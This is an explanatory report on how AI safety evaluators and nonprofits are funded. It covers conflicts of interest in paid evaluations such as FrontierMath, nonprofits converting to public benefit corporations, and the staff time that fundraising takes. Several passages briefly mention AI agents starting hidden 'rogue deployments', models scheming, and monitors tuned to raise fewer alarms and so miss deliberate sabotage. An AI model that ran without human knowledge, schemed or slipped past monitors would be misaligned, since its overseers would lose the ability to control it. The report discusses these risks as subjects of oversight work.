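Evidence from bond ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P's change. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category, which closed the gap. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

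The comparison with Moody's rules out general changes in the bond market, but S&P switched only once, and it may have changed other things at the same time. A less worrying explanation is that S&P's higher ratings were better informed, perhaps because companies share more with an agency they pay. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this with evidence that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once they charged issuers. A contract with an AI company could likewise give an evaluator both better access to the model and a reason to judge it favorably.

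Medicine has far more studies, but most compare research that companies chose to fund with research they didn't. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviews 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

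Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment), so those checks didn't explain the difference. The bias could come from earlier choices, such as which drug to compare the new one with. An AI developer could similarly influence an evaluation by requesting tests only for risks where it expects the model to pass. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so a reader of a paid AI evaluation should want the detailed results as well as the summary.

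Having other funders may slightly reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. But companies may pay the whole cost when they are most confident in a product, so mixed funding may not have caused the lower figure.

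Industry-funded studies don't always favor the product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports smaller benefits in industry-funded early research on statins, which lower cholesterol, although only three of the 49 studies in one comparison had industry funding alone. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate results. An AI developer might similarly want a strict private test before release, but a flattering public one afterwards.

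### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics problems from Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the problems, and Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's role publicly. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%.

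To prevent leaks, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided common online tools. In the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one of Epoch's contractors complained that many of the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. Some had probably assumed that no AI company would see their work. The first four versions of the benchmark's paper didn't mention OpenAI.

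Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who the funder was and what it could see, and that transparency should have been "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and it hadn't named the lab. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

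Epoch AI later said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. This fits Besiroglu's account if the contract only prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI and describing its access. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI developer was paying, but failed to.

The dispute revealed poor disclosure and gave OpenAI's competitors a fair complaint about access. It didn't show that Epoch changed a score or that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch couldn't verify o3's 25% score at first because it was still preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. It later tested the public version of o3 and reported about 10%. Epoch suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. The gap doesn't prove that either score was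 wrong, but Epoch was willing to publish a number that its client probably didn't like.

Tests of later models give some evidence on training. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on problems whose solutions it doesn't. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved, OpenAI has solutions | Solved, OpenAI lacks solutions |
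|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained these models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column. They did worse on those problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better on them in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the test can't rule out a sizeable advantage.

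It also can't detect a less direct benefit that worried several commenters on the LessWrong post. With its own copy of the problems, OpenAI could test many experimental models and keep the methods that worked best. That might improve scores in both columns, and competitors without a copy couldn't do the same.

Ordinary mistakes may also have distorted scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 problems, 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch's audit of the data for OpenAI that year may have helped find the errors.

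Epoch now promises to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, the policy in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* lets companies pay to use the programs that check solutions, but gives none of them exclusive access. This addresses the unfair advantage of exclusive access, which disclosure alone would leave in place.

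### Access without payment

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access. METR charged nothing for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, but relied on access that four companies gave voluntarily. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this access included the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on negotiating the agreements for the project.

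METR still reached the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But some of the supporting details are not public, so readers can't fully judge the strength of the evidence.

METR also offered companies the option to leave the project quietly, which could bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose five companies join a study and one leaves after seeing a damaging draft. The public then reads about four companies without that problem and doesn't know there was a fifth. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

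Access can be harder to replace than money, because a donor can cover the $1M a year that a developer stops paying an evaluator but can't provide the developer's unreleased model. METR soon had reason to ask for access again, for a second risk assessment exercise from August to October 2026.

An evaluator can reduce this dependence by publishing its requests in advance. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes what developers could share, including how to analyze their internal incidents and whether their agents could get away with serious harm. If a company refuses one of these requests, METR can show that it asks the same of every developer, but only if its agreement with the company lets it mention the refusal.

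### An evaluator with one big client

A hypothetical evaluator has 40 staff who cost $250,000 each, including overheads. It earns and spends $10M a year and has $3M in reserve. One developer provides $6M, or 60% of its income.

If the developer leaves, the evaluator loses enough income to pay 24 people. It can keep everyone for six months while it looks for new clients, but that would use up its reserves. If it instead dismissed 24 people immediately and gave each of them three months' pay, at the same cost per person, it would spend $1.5M, half its reserves.

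Suppose the evaluator finds a serious problem with the developer's model, and publishing the finding would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The expected loss is 30% of $6M, or $1.8M a year, enough to pay about seven staff. The evaluator's director can do this calculation unprompted, so the developer doesn't have to threaten anyone.

If the developer paid only $2M, or 20% of the evaluator's income, the same finding would cost the evaluator an expected $600,000. But introducing a 20% cap would halve the evaluator's income to $5M, because with $4M from everyone else it could accept only $1M from its biggest client. To stay at $10M, it would have to double what it earns from others to $8M. The cap also can't go below 20% if five developers provide all the income, because at least one of them must provide a fifth or more.

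### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled payment | A company withholding the fee after a bad result | The company choosing a lenient evaluator |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The company withholding access |
| Fixed fee | Higher pay for a better result | Fear of losing the next contract |
| Right to publish | A company blocking the report | Limits on what the evaluator sees |
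| Random re-checks | False results going unnoticed | A test that asks the wrong questions |
| Disclosure | Readers and contributors not knowing who paid | The conflict of interest itself |
| Cap on income from one client | Dependence on that client | Dependence on the industry as a whole |

On its own, an evaluator can insist on a fixed fee, the right to publish, disclosure and an income cap, although it may lose clients who refuse. These rules would have prevented much of the FrontierMath dispute. But the Gujarat trial's results came from a package that also included pooled payment, random assignment and re-checks, which someone else would have to organize.

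Gujarat's older rules show why it is risky to rely on weaker safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Many auditors still reported false readings. Replacing an AI evaluator every three years would probably achieve little if the developer also chose the next one.

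Assigning evaluators at random requires someone with authority over the companies. Factories in the Gujarat trial had to use the auditor they were assigned, but a developer that takes part voluntarily can cancel the test if it dislikes the evaluator. Qualified evaluators may also be scarce. If there were only three, random assignment would still give a developer its favorite a third of the time.

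Re-checks could start on a smaller scale, with a donor paying a second team to repeat a random 20% of evaluations. If there are ten evaluations a year at $500,000 each, the two repeats would cost $1M. If an evaluator softened three of the ten results, there would be about a 50% chance that the second team would repeat at least one of them. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model available for both teams.

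The repeats would also help measure how much payment affects findings in AI. FrontierMath and METR's report can't show this because neither compares paid and unpaid tests of the same model. Comparing unrelated evaluations would take a long time. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one Cochrane found for drug results would require about 200 paid and 200 unpaid evaluations, assuming half of the unpaid ones were favorable. METR's 22 assessments since 2023 are far too few. Having two teams test the same model would probably require far fewer evaluations, because differences between models would no longer obscure the effect of payment.

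## What happens when a safety nonprofit starts or becomes a company?

An evaluator can pay for its current tests with fees, but it may need to spend millions on a product before it has customers. Investors can provide that money in exchange for shares, which a charity doesn't have. Some safety nonprofits have therefore started a company or moved most of their work into one. They usually choose a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit.

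### Why a charity can't simply convert

A US charity has no owners, so nobody has a stake in it to exchange for shares in a company. Its founding documents must dedicate its assets to charitable purposes even after it closes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). People with control or influence over the charity may not profit from its earnings or assets beyond reasonable pay. Other private interests may benefit only incidentally. A charity that breaks either rule can lose its tax exemption.

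The founders may still start a company, and the company may buy the charity's software or data if it pays fair market value. The IRS's *Public Charities* (2003), part of a manual for the agency's examiners, describes Anclote, a charitable psychiatric hospital whose officers and directors sold it to a company the board had created. The price was over $1M below fair market value, and a court agreed that the hospital should lose its tax exemption. The court accepted that appraisers can disagree, so it asked only whether the price fell within a reasonable range.

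That range may be wide for an AI safety group. Unlike a hospital, which has buildings and income from patients, a half-finished tool for testing models may have no income and only one plausible buyer, the people who built it.

The IRS can also tax the people involved. Suppose a public charity sells software worth $2M to its founders' company for $1.5M. The buyer owes 25% of the $500,000 difference, or $125,000, and another $1M if it doesn't correct the underpayment in time. A director who knowingly approved the sale owes 10% of the difference, up to $20,000.

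Private foundations face a stricter rule, which taxes most sales to insiders even at a fair price. If a foundation sold the same software for the full $2M, the buyer would owe a 10% tax, or $200,000, plus $4M if nobody reversed the deal. A nonprofit that has failed the public support test may therefore in practice be unable to sell its work to its founders.

Even a sale at fair market value may involve private benefit, according to the IRS, and a public charity can lose its exemption if that benefit is substantial. A charity that existed mainly to develop a product for its founders' future company might have this problem.

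### Subsidiary, spin-off or move

A charity can own a company as a subsidiary, choose its directors and collect its profits as dividends. This suits a nonprofit with a side business, such as private consulting, that it wants to keep separate from its research. If outside investors join, the charity has to watch how much control it gives up. In another case from the manual, Redlands Surgical Services helped run a surgery center in partnership with a for-profit company. A court ruled that Redlands didn't qualify for tax exemption because it had let the for-profit company take effective control.

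In a spin-off, a separate company takes over one project and the charity keeps the rest. The charity may own some of the company's shares but doesn't run it. A charity can also move its main work and most of its staff into a new company, which may leave the charity with money but few staff to use it.

The nonprofit Ought did something between a spin-off and a full move. It had built Elicit, an AI tool that helps researchers find and summarize scientific papers, and had raised $3.8M from donors for what it called a "research-product hybrid". In September 2023, it sold the intellectual property to a new PBC, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there. Anclote's directors had been on both sides of their deal, but according to Ought (2023), three directors with no conflict of interest in the new company decided on Ought's sale, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent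 valuation.

Elicit raised $9M from investors, led by the venture fund Fifty Years, and said at the time that over 200,000 researchers used its tool every month. Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but it owns shares in Elicit and may resume its work if the company makes enough money for its investors.

Shares are riskier than cash, but they let the charity benefit if the company succeeds. Suppose a charity can sell its software for $1M in cash or 5% of the new company. If two later investment rounds each reduce existing owners' stakes by a fifth, the charity's 5% becomes 3.2%, which would be worth $6.4M if the company sold for $200M. If the shares would otherwise be worth nothing, they are the better deal on average when the chance of that sale is above 16%. A charity that needs the money for next year's salaries should probably still take the cash.

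### Apollo Research

Until 2026, Apollo Research was a project of its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and relied mainly on donations, including a $2.2M general support grant from Open Philanthropy. On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It expected demand for its research and evaluations to keep growing, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it.

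Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move to the new company, and the company paid the nonprofit that amount. Apollo's announcement gives neither the price nor the names of the people who approved the sale for the nonprofit, so outsiders can check less than they could in Ought's case. Donors had some warning, because Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company and had told foundations the same.

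Fifty Years, now called 50Y, led Apollo's first investment round too. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and Macroscopic Ventures. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to raise. The money is for a product team, which Apollo keeps separate from its research.

By May, Apollo had a product called Watcher for companies that use AI coding agents. Watcher blocks an agent's undesirable actions as they happen and lets security staff analyze past failures, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Apollo was also still studying whether future models will scheme, meaning secretly pursue their own goals. Evaluations had become its second priority in that research because they can't show what the next generation of models will do. But it hasn't given them up, and in November it reported on a four-month pilot in which six of its evaluators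 worked with OpenAI.

Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo's research and governance work. The governance team, which planned to open a Washington office in June, writes about topics such as how AI developers use their own models internally. Few customers would pay for this work. Donations are harder to accept now that Apollo is a company, because individuals can't deduct gifts to a company from their taxes, and private foundations have to do the same extra work as for any recipient that isn't a public charity.

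Becoming a company brought Apollo a new kind of money, but some of it came from Macroscopic, an investor that was already one of the field's larger donors. According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic has also invested in Anthropic, whose models Apollo tests. Apollo's rule against investment from companies it evaluates doesn't obviously cover an investor in one of them.

When Apollo announced the change, it hadn't decided what would happen to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's remaining money has to serve its mission, for example by supporting other evaluators or research on scheming. If the nonprofit paid Apollo's company for such research, it would have to show that the price was fair.

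### Luthien's shorter route

Luthien, a much younger group that makes products for coding agents, later took the same legal form as Apollo. It had joined Seldon Lab, an accelerator that gives startups money and several months of support but accepts only for-profits. Luthien also wanted to move faster than grant cycles allow, and was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether its donors could deduct their gifts.

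The accelerator offered a lot of money for such a young group. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* says Seldon invests up to $500,000, about 19 times Manifund's average grant in 2025. Seldon Lab is a for-profit business, but it sought funding for Luthien's batch through Manifund. People who want to support AI safety may therefore fund a program that requires nonprofits to become companies.

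Luthien didn't need to buy any intellectual property from its nonprofit because, it says, its founders signed their work over directly to the PBC when they set it up. This is simpler than Apollo's valuation, but it works only if the founders owned everything they transferred. If staff had written the software for the nonprofit, the nonprofit would probably have owned it, and the company would have had to pay for it. Luthien also contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and settled case by case what to do with the remaining money.

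A group that expects to need investors could avoid trouble by choosing its legal form before it accepts grants. Luthien's route would have been much harder after several years of donor-funded research.

### An offer that EleutherAI refused

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research lab that studies and shares open AI models. Its head, Stella Biderman, says a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100M for the lab, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that she declined. Biderman wants some AI experts to have no financial interest in the technology's commercial success.

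EleutherAI accepts grants from AI companies to pay for research. To take $100M from investors, it would have had to build a business large enough to repay them many times over. EleutherAI has mostly stopped competing to build large models because richer organizations already do it, and investors would probably have wanted it to start again.

Biderman refused the money, but donors are still suspicious. Foundations ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. In December 2024 it proposed freeing that arm from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after outside pressure. In October 2025 OpenAI finished restructuring, and the arm became a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. The nonprofit's shares were worth about $130B, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Chronicle of Philanthropy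 reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change with oversight conditions.

A donor who worries about this could add a condition to the grant agreement. For example, if the work moves into a company within five years, a charity of the donor's choice would receive shares in proportion to the grant. That would protect the money's charitable purpose, though it wouldn't bring back the nonprofit.

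### Do safety products reduce extreme risks?

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a personal defense of the new direction, *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can carry out safety research projects that would take an expert six months or more. He argues that some tools can make such systems safer and earn a profit. These include software for monitoring agents, attacking models to find weaknesses, and studying how models work internally.

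Hobbhahn mainly argues that customers provide quick and plentiful feedback. A customer whose agent leaks private data will notice and complain, and what the monitor's developer learns from fixing it may help catch more dangerous behavior later. A research group can't easily get this much evidence from its own experiments. The argument assumes that future systems will resemble current ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, and Hobbhahn says that anyone who rejects this assumption shouldn't be convinced by the rest.

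He also argues that safety work will need more money than donors can quickly provide, and he guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy. He expected that an organization could usefully spend $10–100M on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. $100M is well over twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its applicants combined in 2025.

Hobbhahn gives three reasons not to leave safety products to ordinary companies, even if they are profitable. The market could take years to develop unless somebody sets out to create it. Purely commercial firms lack the necessary experience, and they would tend to wait for a problem to occur, which is too late if the problem is a catastrophe.

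One commenter on the post was considering building monitors too, but worried that customers would really be buying reliability. A better monitor might persuade companies to use AI agents they would otherwise consider too risky, which would make AI development more profitable. Hobbhahn replied that monitors were unlikely to advance the most capable models and that Apollo had considered this risk in depth before deciding to build them. The commenter's point about profits still holds, because a product that makes agents more useful increases demand for them.

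Customers' wishes can also make a monitor worse at its most important job, guarding against extreme risks. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and the monitor flags 1% of them. At three minutes each, checking those 1,000 alarms takes 50 hours of staff time, so the customer would much prefer 100. A monitor that raised only 100 alarms would be more popular, but the 900 it dropped could include the rare signs of deliberate sabotage.

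Hobbhahn calls this kind of pressure "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that those developers pay more for capability tests or training environments. He also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own, because a founder can nearly always argue that profitable work outside safety will pay for more safety work later. Another commenter argues this, advising founders to build whatever sells and return to safety with more capital.

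How much of the product work has to be useful depends on what the nonprofit could have done instead. Suppose it could have spent $5M a year on research, while the company spends $4M on research and $6M on its product. If a fraction t of the product spending is as useful for reducing extreme risks as research, the company does better when

4 + 6t > 5

or when t is above 17%. If commercial pressure then cuts research to $2M and raises product spending to $8M, t has to exceed 38%. Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising case but says that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

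He doesn't recommend the model for everyone. Theoretical research and most governance work have no obvious product, so he thinks groups such as MIRI should remain nonprofits. For undecided founders, he suggests six months of funding that becomes either a donation or an investment, depending on which legal form they choose.

### Which safeguards could investors remove?

A PBC's public purpose is less binding than a charity's because shareholders can usually vote to drop it. In Delaware, where Luthien registered, this normally takes the board's approval and a majority of the voting shares. The AI developer xAI, which registered in Nevada, gave up its benefit-corporation status in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI did so quietly and still claimed the status in court a year later.

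Apollo has added "mission seats" to its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario. Apollo has reserved the third board seat for a mission director, and also the sixth if the board grows that large. Mission directors would therefore hold at most a third of the votes, so the other directors could always outvote them. They can still see the company's plans, ask awkward questions and resign in public.

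Luthien's charter allows an outside body to elect a similar director, but Luthien has put off the appointment and set no deadline. For now it relies on pledges by its two founders and on their special shares, which have seven votes each. If the founders own a fraction x of all the shares, their fraction of the votes is

7x/(1 + 6x)

so they keep at least half of the votes until they own less than 12.5% of the company. This protects them from investors for a long time. It doesn't protect the mission from the founders, who could sell their shares or change their minds.

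| Safeguard | Example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Apollo, Elicit, Luthien | The board and shareholders vote to drop it |
| Mission directors | Apollo | Other directors outvote them |
| Founders' extra votes | Luthien | The founders leave or change their minds |
| Outside trust that elects directors | Anthropic | A large majority of shareholders changes the rules |
| Shares owned by a charity | Ought's stake in Elicit | New investment shrinks the stake |

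A charity could protect itself better by owning a special share that let it veto changes to the company's purpose or board. Shareholders couldn't remove that right without the charity's consent, but they could refuse to invest again until it agreed. If the company had only three months of cash left, the charity might have to agree. Founders have much more bargaining power when investors are competing to invest, as they were in Apollo's first round, so that is the best time to ask for a veto.

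## How much staff time does raising money from many sources take?

Each new customer, investor, government or donor takes staff time to win over. AI safety nonprofits rarely publish how many hours they spend on fundraising, but academics often report spending several weeks on a single grant application. Nonprofits' applications are usually shorter, but six small funders can still easily take more staff time than one large funder and give less money.

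### The work behind each source

Staff have to find a suitable funder, apply, answer questions, report on how they spent the money and keep in touch between grants. The invented example below shows how staff might divide 120 hours a year spent on one source.

| Task | Hours | What staff can reuse for another funder |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the funder | 15 | Research on who funds similar work |
| Applying | 50 | Team biographies, past results, parts of the budget |
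| Answering questions | 15 | Answers to common questions |
| Reporting | 25 | Accounts and a list of achievements |
| Keeping in touch | 15 | A newsletter |

Staff have to repeat every task for each source. Funders have different priorities, forms and rules on which costs they cover, so staff have to adapt the argument and the budget each time. Governments tend to want the most detailed records.

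Reusing an old application saves only a modest amount of time. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) found in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* that Australian medical researchers spent 38 working days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmitted one, a saving of about a quarter. A researcher who tracked the hours for *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It* spent 80–100 hours on each proposal and barely any less when recycling an old one. The research plan was a fraction of the work, and even closely related proposals needed different plans to suit each funder.

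The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) requires even past grantees to submit a new application for each round, partly because its recommenders change. SFF also makes matching pledges, which it intends to diversify grantees' income, but a grantee has to raise money from other donors before it can collect the match.

A public appeal can reach hundreds of donors at once, but it takes a lot of writing. Lightcone's 2025 appeal was almost 15,000 words long, which would have taken about 60 hours to write at 250 finished words an hour, not counting time spent answering comments. The work also continues after the deadline. MIRI had to reconcile pledges, mailed checks, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor-advised funds, some of which arrived the following year.

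MIRI also expected to spend a lot of time on fundraising in 2026, until two large gifts arrived. Depending on large donors can save a nonprofit a lot of work.

### Measured hours in academia

Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists who had applied for US government grants. On average, lead researchers spent 116 hours on their latest proposal and their colleagues spent another 55. The Australian survey covered 285 researchers. Schweiger (2023), in *Can’t We Do Better?*, surveyed applicants for Austrian energy research grants. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes small Australian health grants with a much shorter application.

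The table converts the US hours into days of 7.5 hours. The last column divides the time per application by the success rate.

| Study | Days per application | Success rate | Days per grant won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel and von Hippel | 23 | 26% | about 86 |
| Herbert and colleagues | 34 | 21% | about 160 |
| Schweiger | about 50 | about 17% | about 300 |
| *Streamlined research funding* | 7 | 9% | about 77 |

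A short form doesn't necessarily save time if few applicants win. The streamlined grants averaged about AU$57,000, so researchers spent around 135 days for every AU$100,000 awarded. Australia's main medical grants averaged about AU$630,000 and took only 26 days per AU$100,000, even though applications ran to 80–120 pages.

In the US and Australian surveys, researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win. Weaker applicants may have needed more time, so the extra time may still have helped. But a director should probably send a clear and accurate application rather than spend another week polishing it.

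Previous success was a better predictor of winning a grant. Among 50 researchers in the US survey, 17 of the 35 who had recently won a grant won another, while only one of the other 15 was successful. The sample is small, and strong teams would tend to win repeatedly anyway. Still, a nonprofit probably has worse odds with a new funder than with one that already supports it.

The newest estimate, in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), puts the total cost of applying for and reviewing UK research grants at 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of that cost, and lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on an application. Frequent applicants needed less time, so a nonprofit's first few applications may be its slowest. However, only 11% of the people contacted responded, and those with strong feelings about the process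 may have been more likely to respond.

These figures may not apply to AI safety nonprofits. Private funders often want a few pages and a conversation instead of a full scientific proposal, and some of CAIP's donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour call. But academics can usually get help from a university finance office, while a small nonprofit has to prepare its own budgets and accounts. The surveys also leave out the time researchers spend on reporting and keeping in touch with funders. The academic figures are probably a better guide to government programs such as the Alignment Project than to Manifund.

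### Five people and six funders

A hypothetical group has five staff who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 9,000 hours in total. If it has one funder and spends 150 hours on the renewal and related work, fundraising takes under 2% of its staff time. If it has six sources that take 120 hours each, fundraising takes 720 hours, or 8%.

The director usually has to do much of this because funders want to hear from the person in charge. If she does two-thirds of it, she spends 480 hours, more than a quarter of her working year. In a new research group, she may also be the best researcher. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations*, by a nonprofit specialist who is new to AI safety, describes founders who do operations work instead of research that only they can do.

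Finding six funders takes longer than keeping them. If the group starts with one funder and wants five more, and each application has a 25% chance of success, it would need about 20 applications. Each application would take 80 hours for the first three tasks in the table above, and each of the five successful ones would take another 40 hours of reporting and contact. The total would be 1,800 hours, or a year of full-time work for one of the five staff.

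The results would also vary a lot. A group that makes six independent applications, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 26% chance of winning nothing.

### When is one more source worth the time?

Let p be the chance of winning, A the amount and h the expected hours. The income per hour is pA/h. A second funder also gives some protection if the main one leaves. If q is the chance of that happening and L is the loss that the new grant would then prevent, the full value per hour is

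p(A + qL)/h

Suppose the director could apply for a $100,000 grant with a 25% chance of success. She would spend 80 hours applying and another 40 if she won, so h, the expected time, is 90 hours. The expected income is about $278 an hour. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the main funder leaves, and that the new grant would then let the group keep two researchers who would cost a total of $200,000 to replace. This protection adds about $56 an hour, bringing the total to about $333.

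If the director costs the group $250,000 a year, or about $140 an hour, the application is worthwhile unless she has something much better to do. With the same odds and hours, a $20,000 grant would bring in only $56 an hour, and a grant would have to be at least $50,000 to cover the cost of her time, leaving aside any protection it provides. A Manifund proposal for $26,000, its average grant in 2025, would be worth up to about 46 hours of her time at the same odds.

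Renewing the main grant should come first. If 150 hours of work on the renewal give an 80% chance of $1M, the expected return is over $5,000 an hour. But another 90 hours may barely improve the odds, so once the application is good enough, the director should compare what those extra hours would add to the renewal with what they could raise from a new source.

The rule overstates the value of a grant that pays only for a new project. The group can't use that money to cover existing salaries if its main funder leaves, so L is close to zero, and the group also has to do the new project.

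### Can larger organizations diversify?

Some people in the field argue that mid-sized and large organizations will struggle to diversify at their current budgets. One average SFF grant, about $390,000 in 2025, would cover more than half the budget of a group that spends $500,000 a year. A group that spends $5M would need six or seven grants of that size, each from a different funder, to cover half. If each application had a 25% chance of success, the group would have to make about 26 applications, and Manifund lists far fewer large AI safety funders than that.

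The larger group could spare the hours more easily. Those 26 applications and the reports that followed would take about 2,300 hours, or 6% of 20 staff members' time, but the group would run out of funders to ask. It could reach the same percentage by cutting its budget, but then it would do less work just to look more diversified.

Others reply that these organizations should ask funders outside AI safety, because learning to explain the work to outsiders is useful even when the funder declines. Outside money also leaves more safety funding for other groups. A survey of academic applicants by Pollitt and colleagues offers some support for the idea that applying is useful in itself, with 80% saying it helped refine their thinking and 85% saying it helped them develop new collaborations. But these are applicants' own impressions, and they probably learn less from their tenth application than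 from their first.

Winning over a general foundation can take years, and the foundation may want the group to work on the foundation's priorities. METR has won support from Pew and Packard, so it is possible, at least for an organization with an unusually strong record. For most large organizations, I think two or three substantial outside funders is a more realistic goal than a dozen small ones.

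### Ways to save time

If the hypothetical group's six funders accepted a shared application, the group would do 50 hours of writing once instead of six times, saving 250 hours a year. Fundraising would fall from 8% of staff time to about 5%. *Lightcone Commons* describes a similar system, which lets applicants structure most of their answers as they like. Much of the remaining work falls on evaluators, who need at least 40–50 hours to get started and 20–30 hours for each later round. The drawback for applicants is that a weak application reaches all the funders at once.

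Sharing evaluations could also help funders. 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that a shortage of grantmaking capacity could delay much of the new money by years.

Shorter forms are less certain to save time. Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*, found that Australian researchers took longer on average after the application was shortened. Applicants may have set aside a fixed amount of time for it, or worked harder because competition had increased. Two-stage applications can also save less time than expected. UK researchers interviewed for *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* said they still had to plan much of the project and get approvals before the first stage.

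Longer grants save time more reliably. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that researchers often have to start applying again soon after they win a grant. If the group's six grants each lasted three years and two expired each year, it would spend 160 hours a year on renewals and 240 on reports and contact, for a total of 400 hours instead of 720. It would also never lose all its funding at the same time.

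A nonprofit can also hire a fundraiser. Suppose one costs $150,000 a year and can take over two-thirds of the work, or 80 hours per source. At $140 an hour, this frees staff time worth $11,200 per source, so with about 14 sources the fundraiser covers her cost even if she raises no extra money. With six, she would also have to raise about $83,000 a year in extra money to cover it.

A five-person group would do better with a fundraiser who works a little over one day a week, which would cost about $40,000 a year and free staff time worth $67,000. Three or four small groups could share one full-time fundraiser, but they would need to agree on what that person should do when two of them want to approach the same donor.

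## Are several donors from one community really several sources?

Having several donors from one community is safer than having one, but often not by much. Donors who know each other, work in the same industry and use the same advice tend to start and stop giving at the same time. A nonprofit that has spent hundreds of hours winning six such donors may still depend on a single thing, such as the price of AI shares or the opinion of one adviser.

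### The effective number of donors

Suppose n donors each give the same amount on average, and each donor's gifts vary from year to year with standard deviation σ. The correlation r between any two donors is 0 if their gifts vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average gift then has a standard deviation of

σ√[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n]

With independent donors, it would be σ/√n. The effective number of donors is how many independent donors would give the same stability:

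n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

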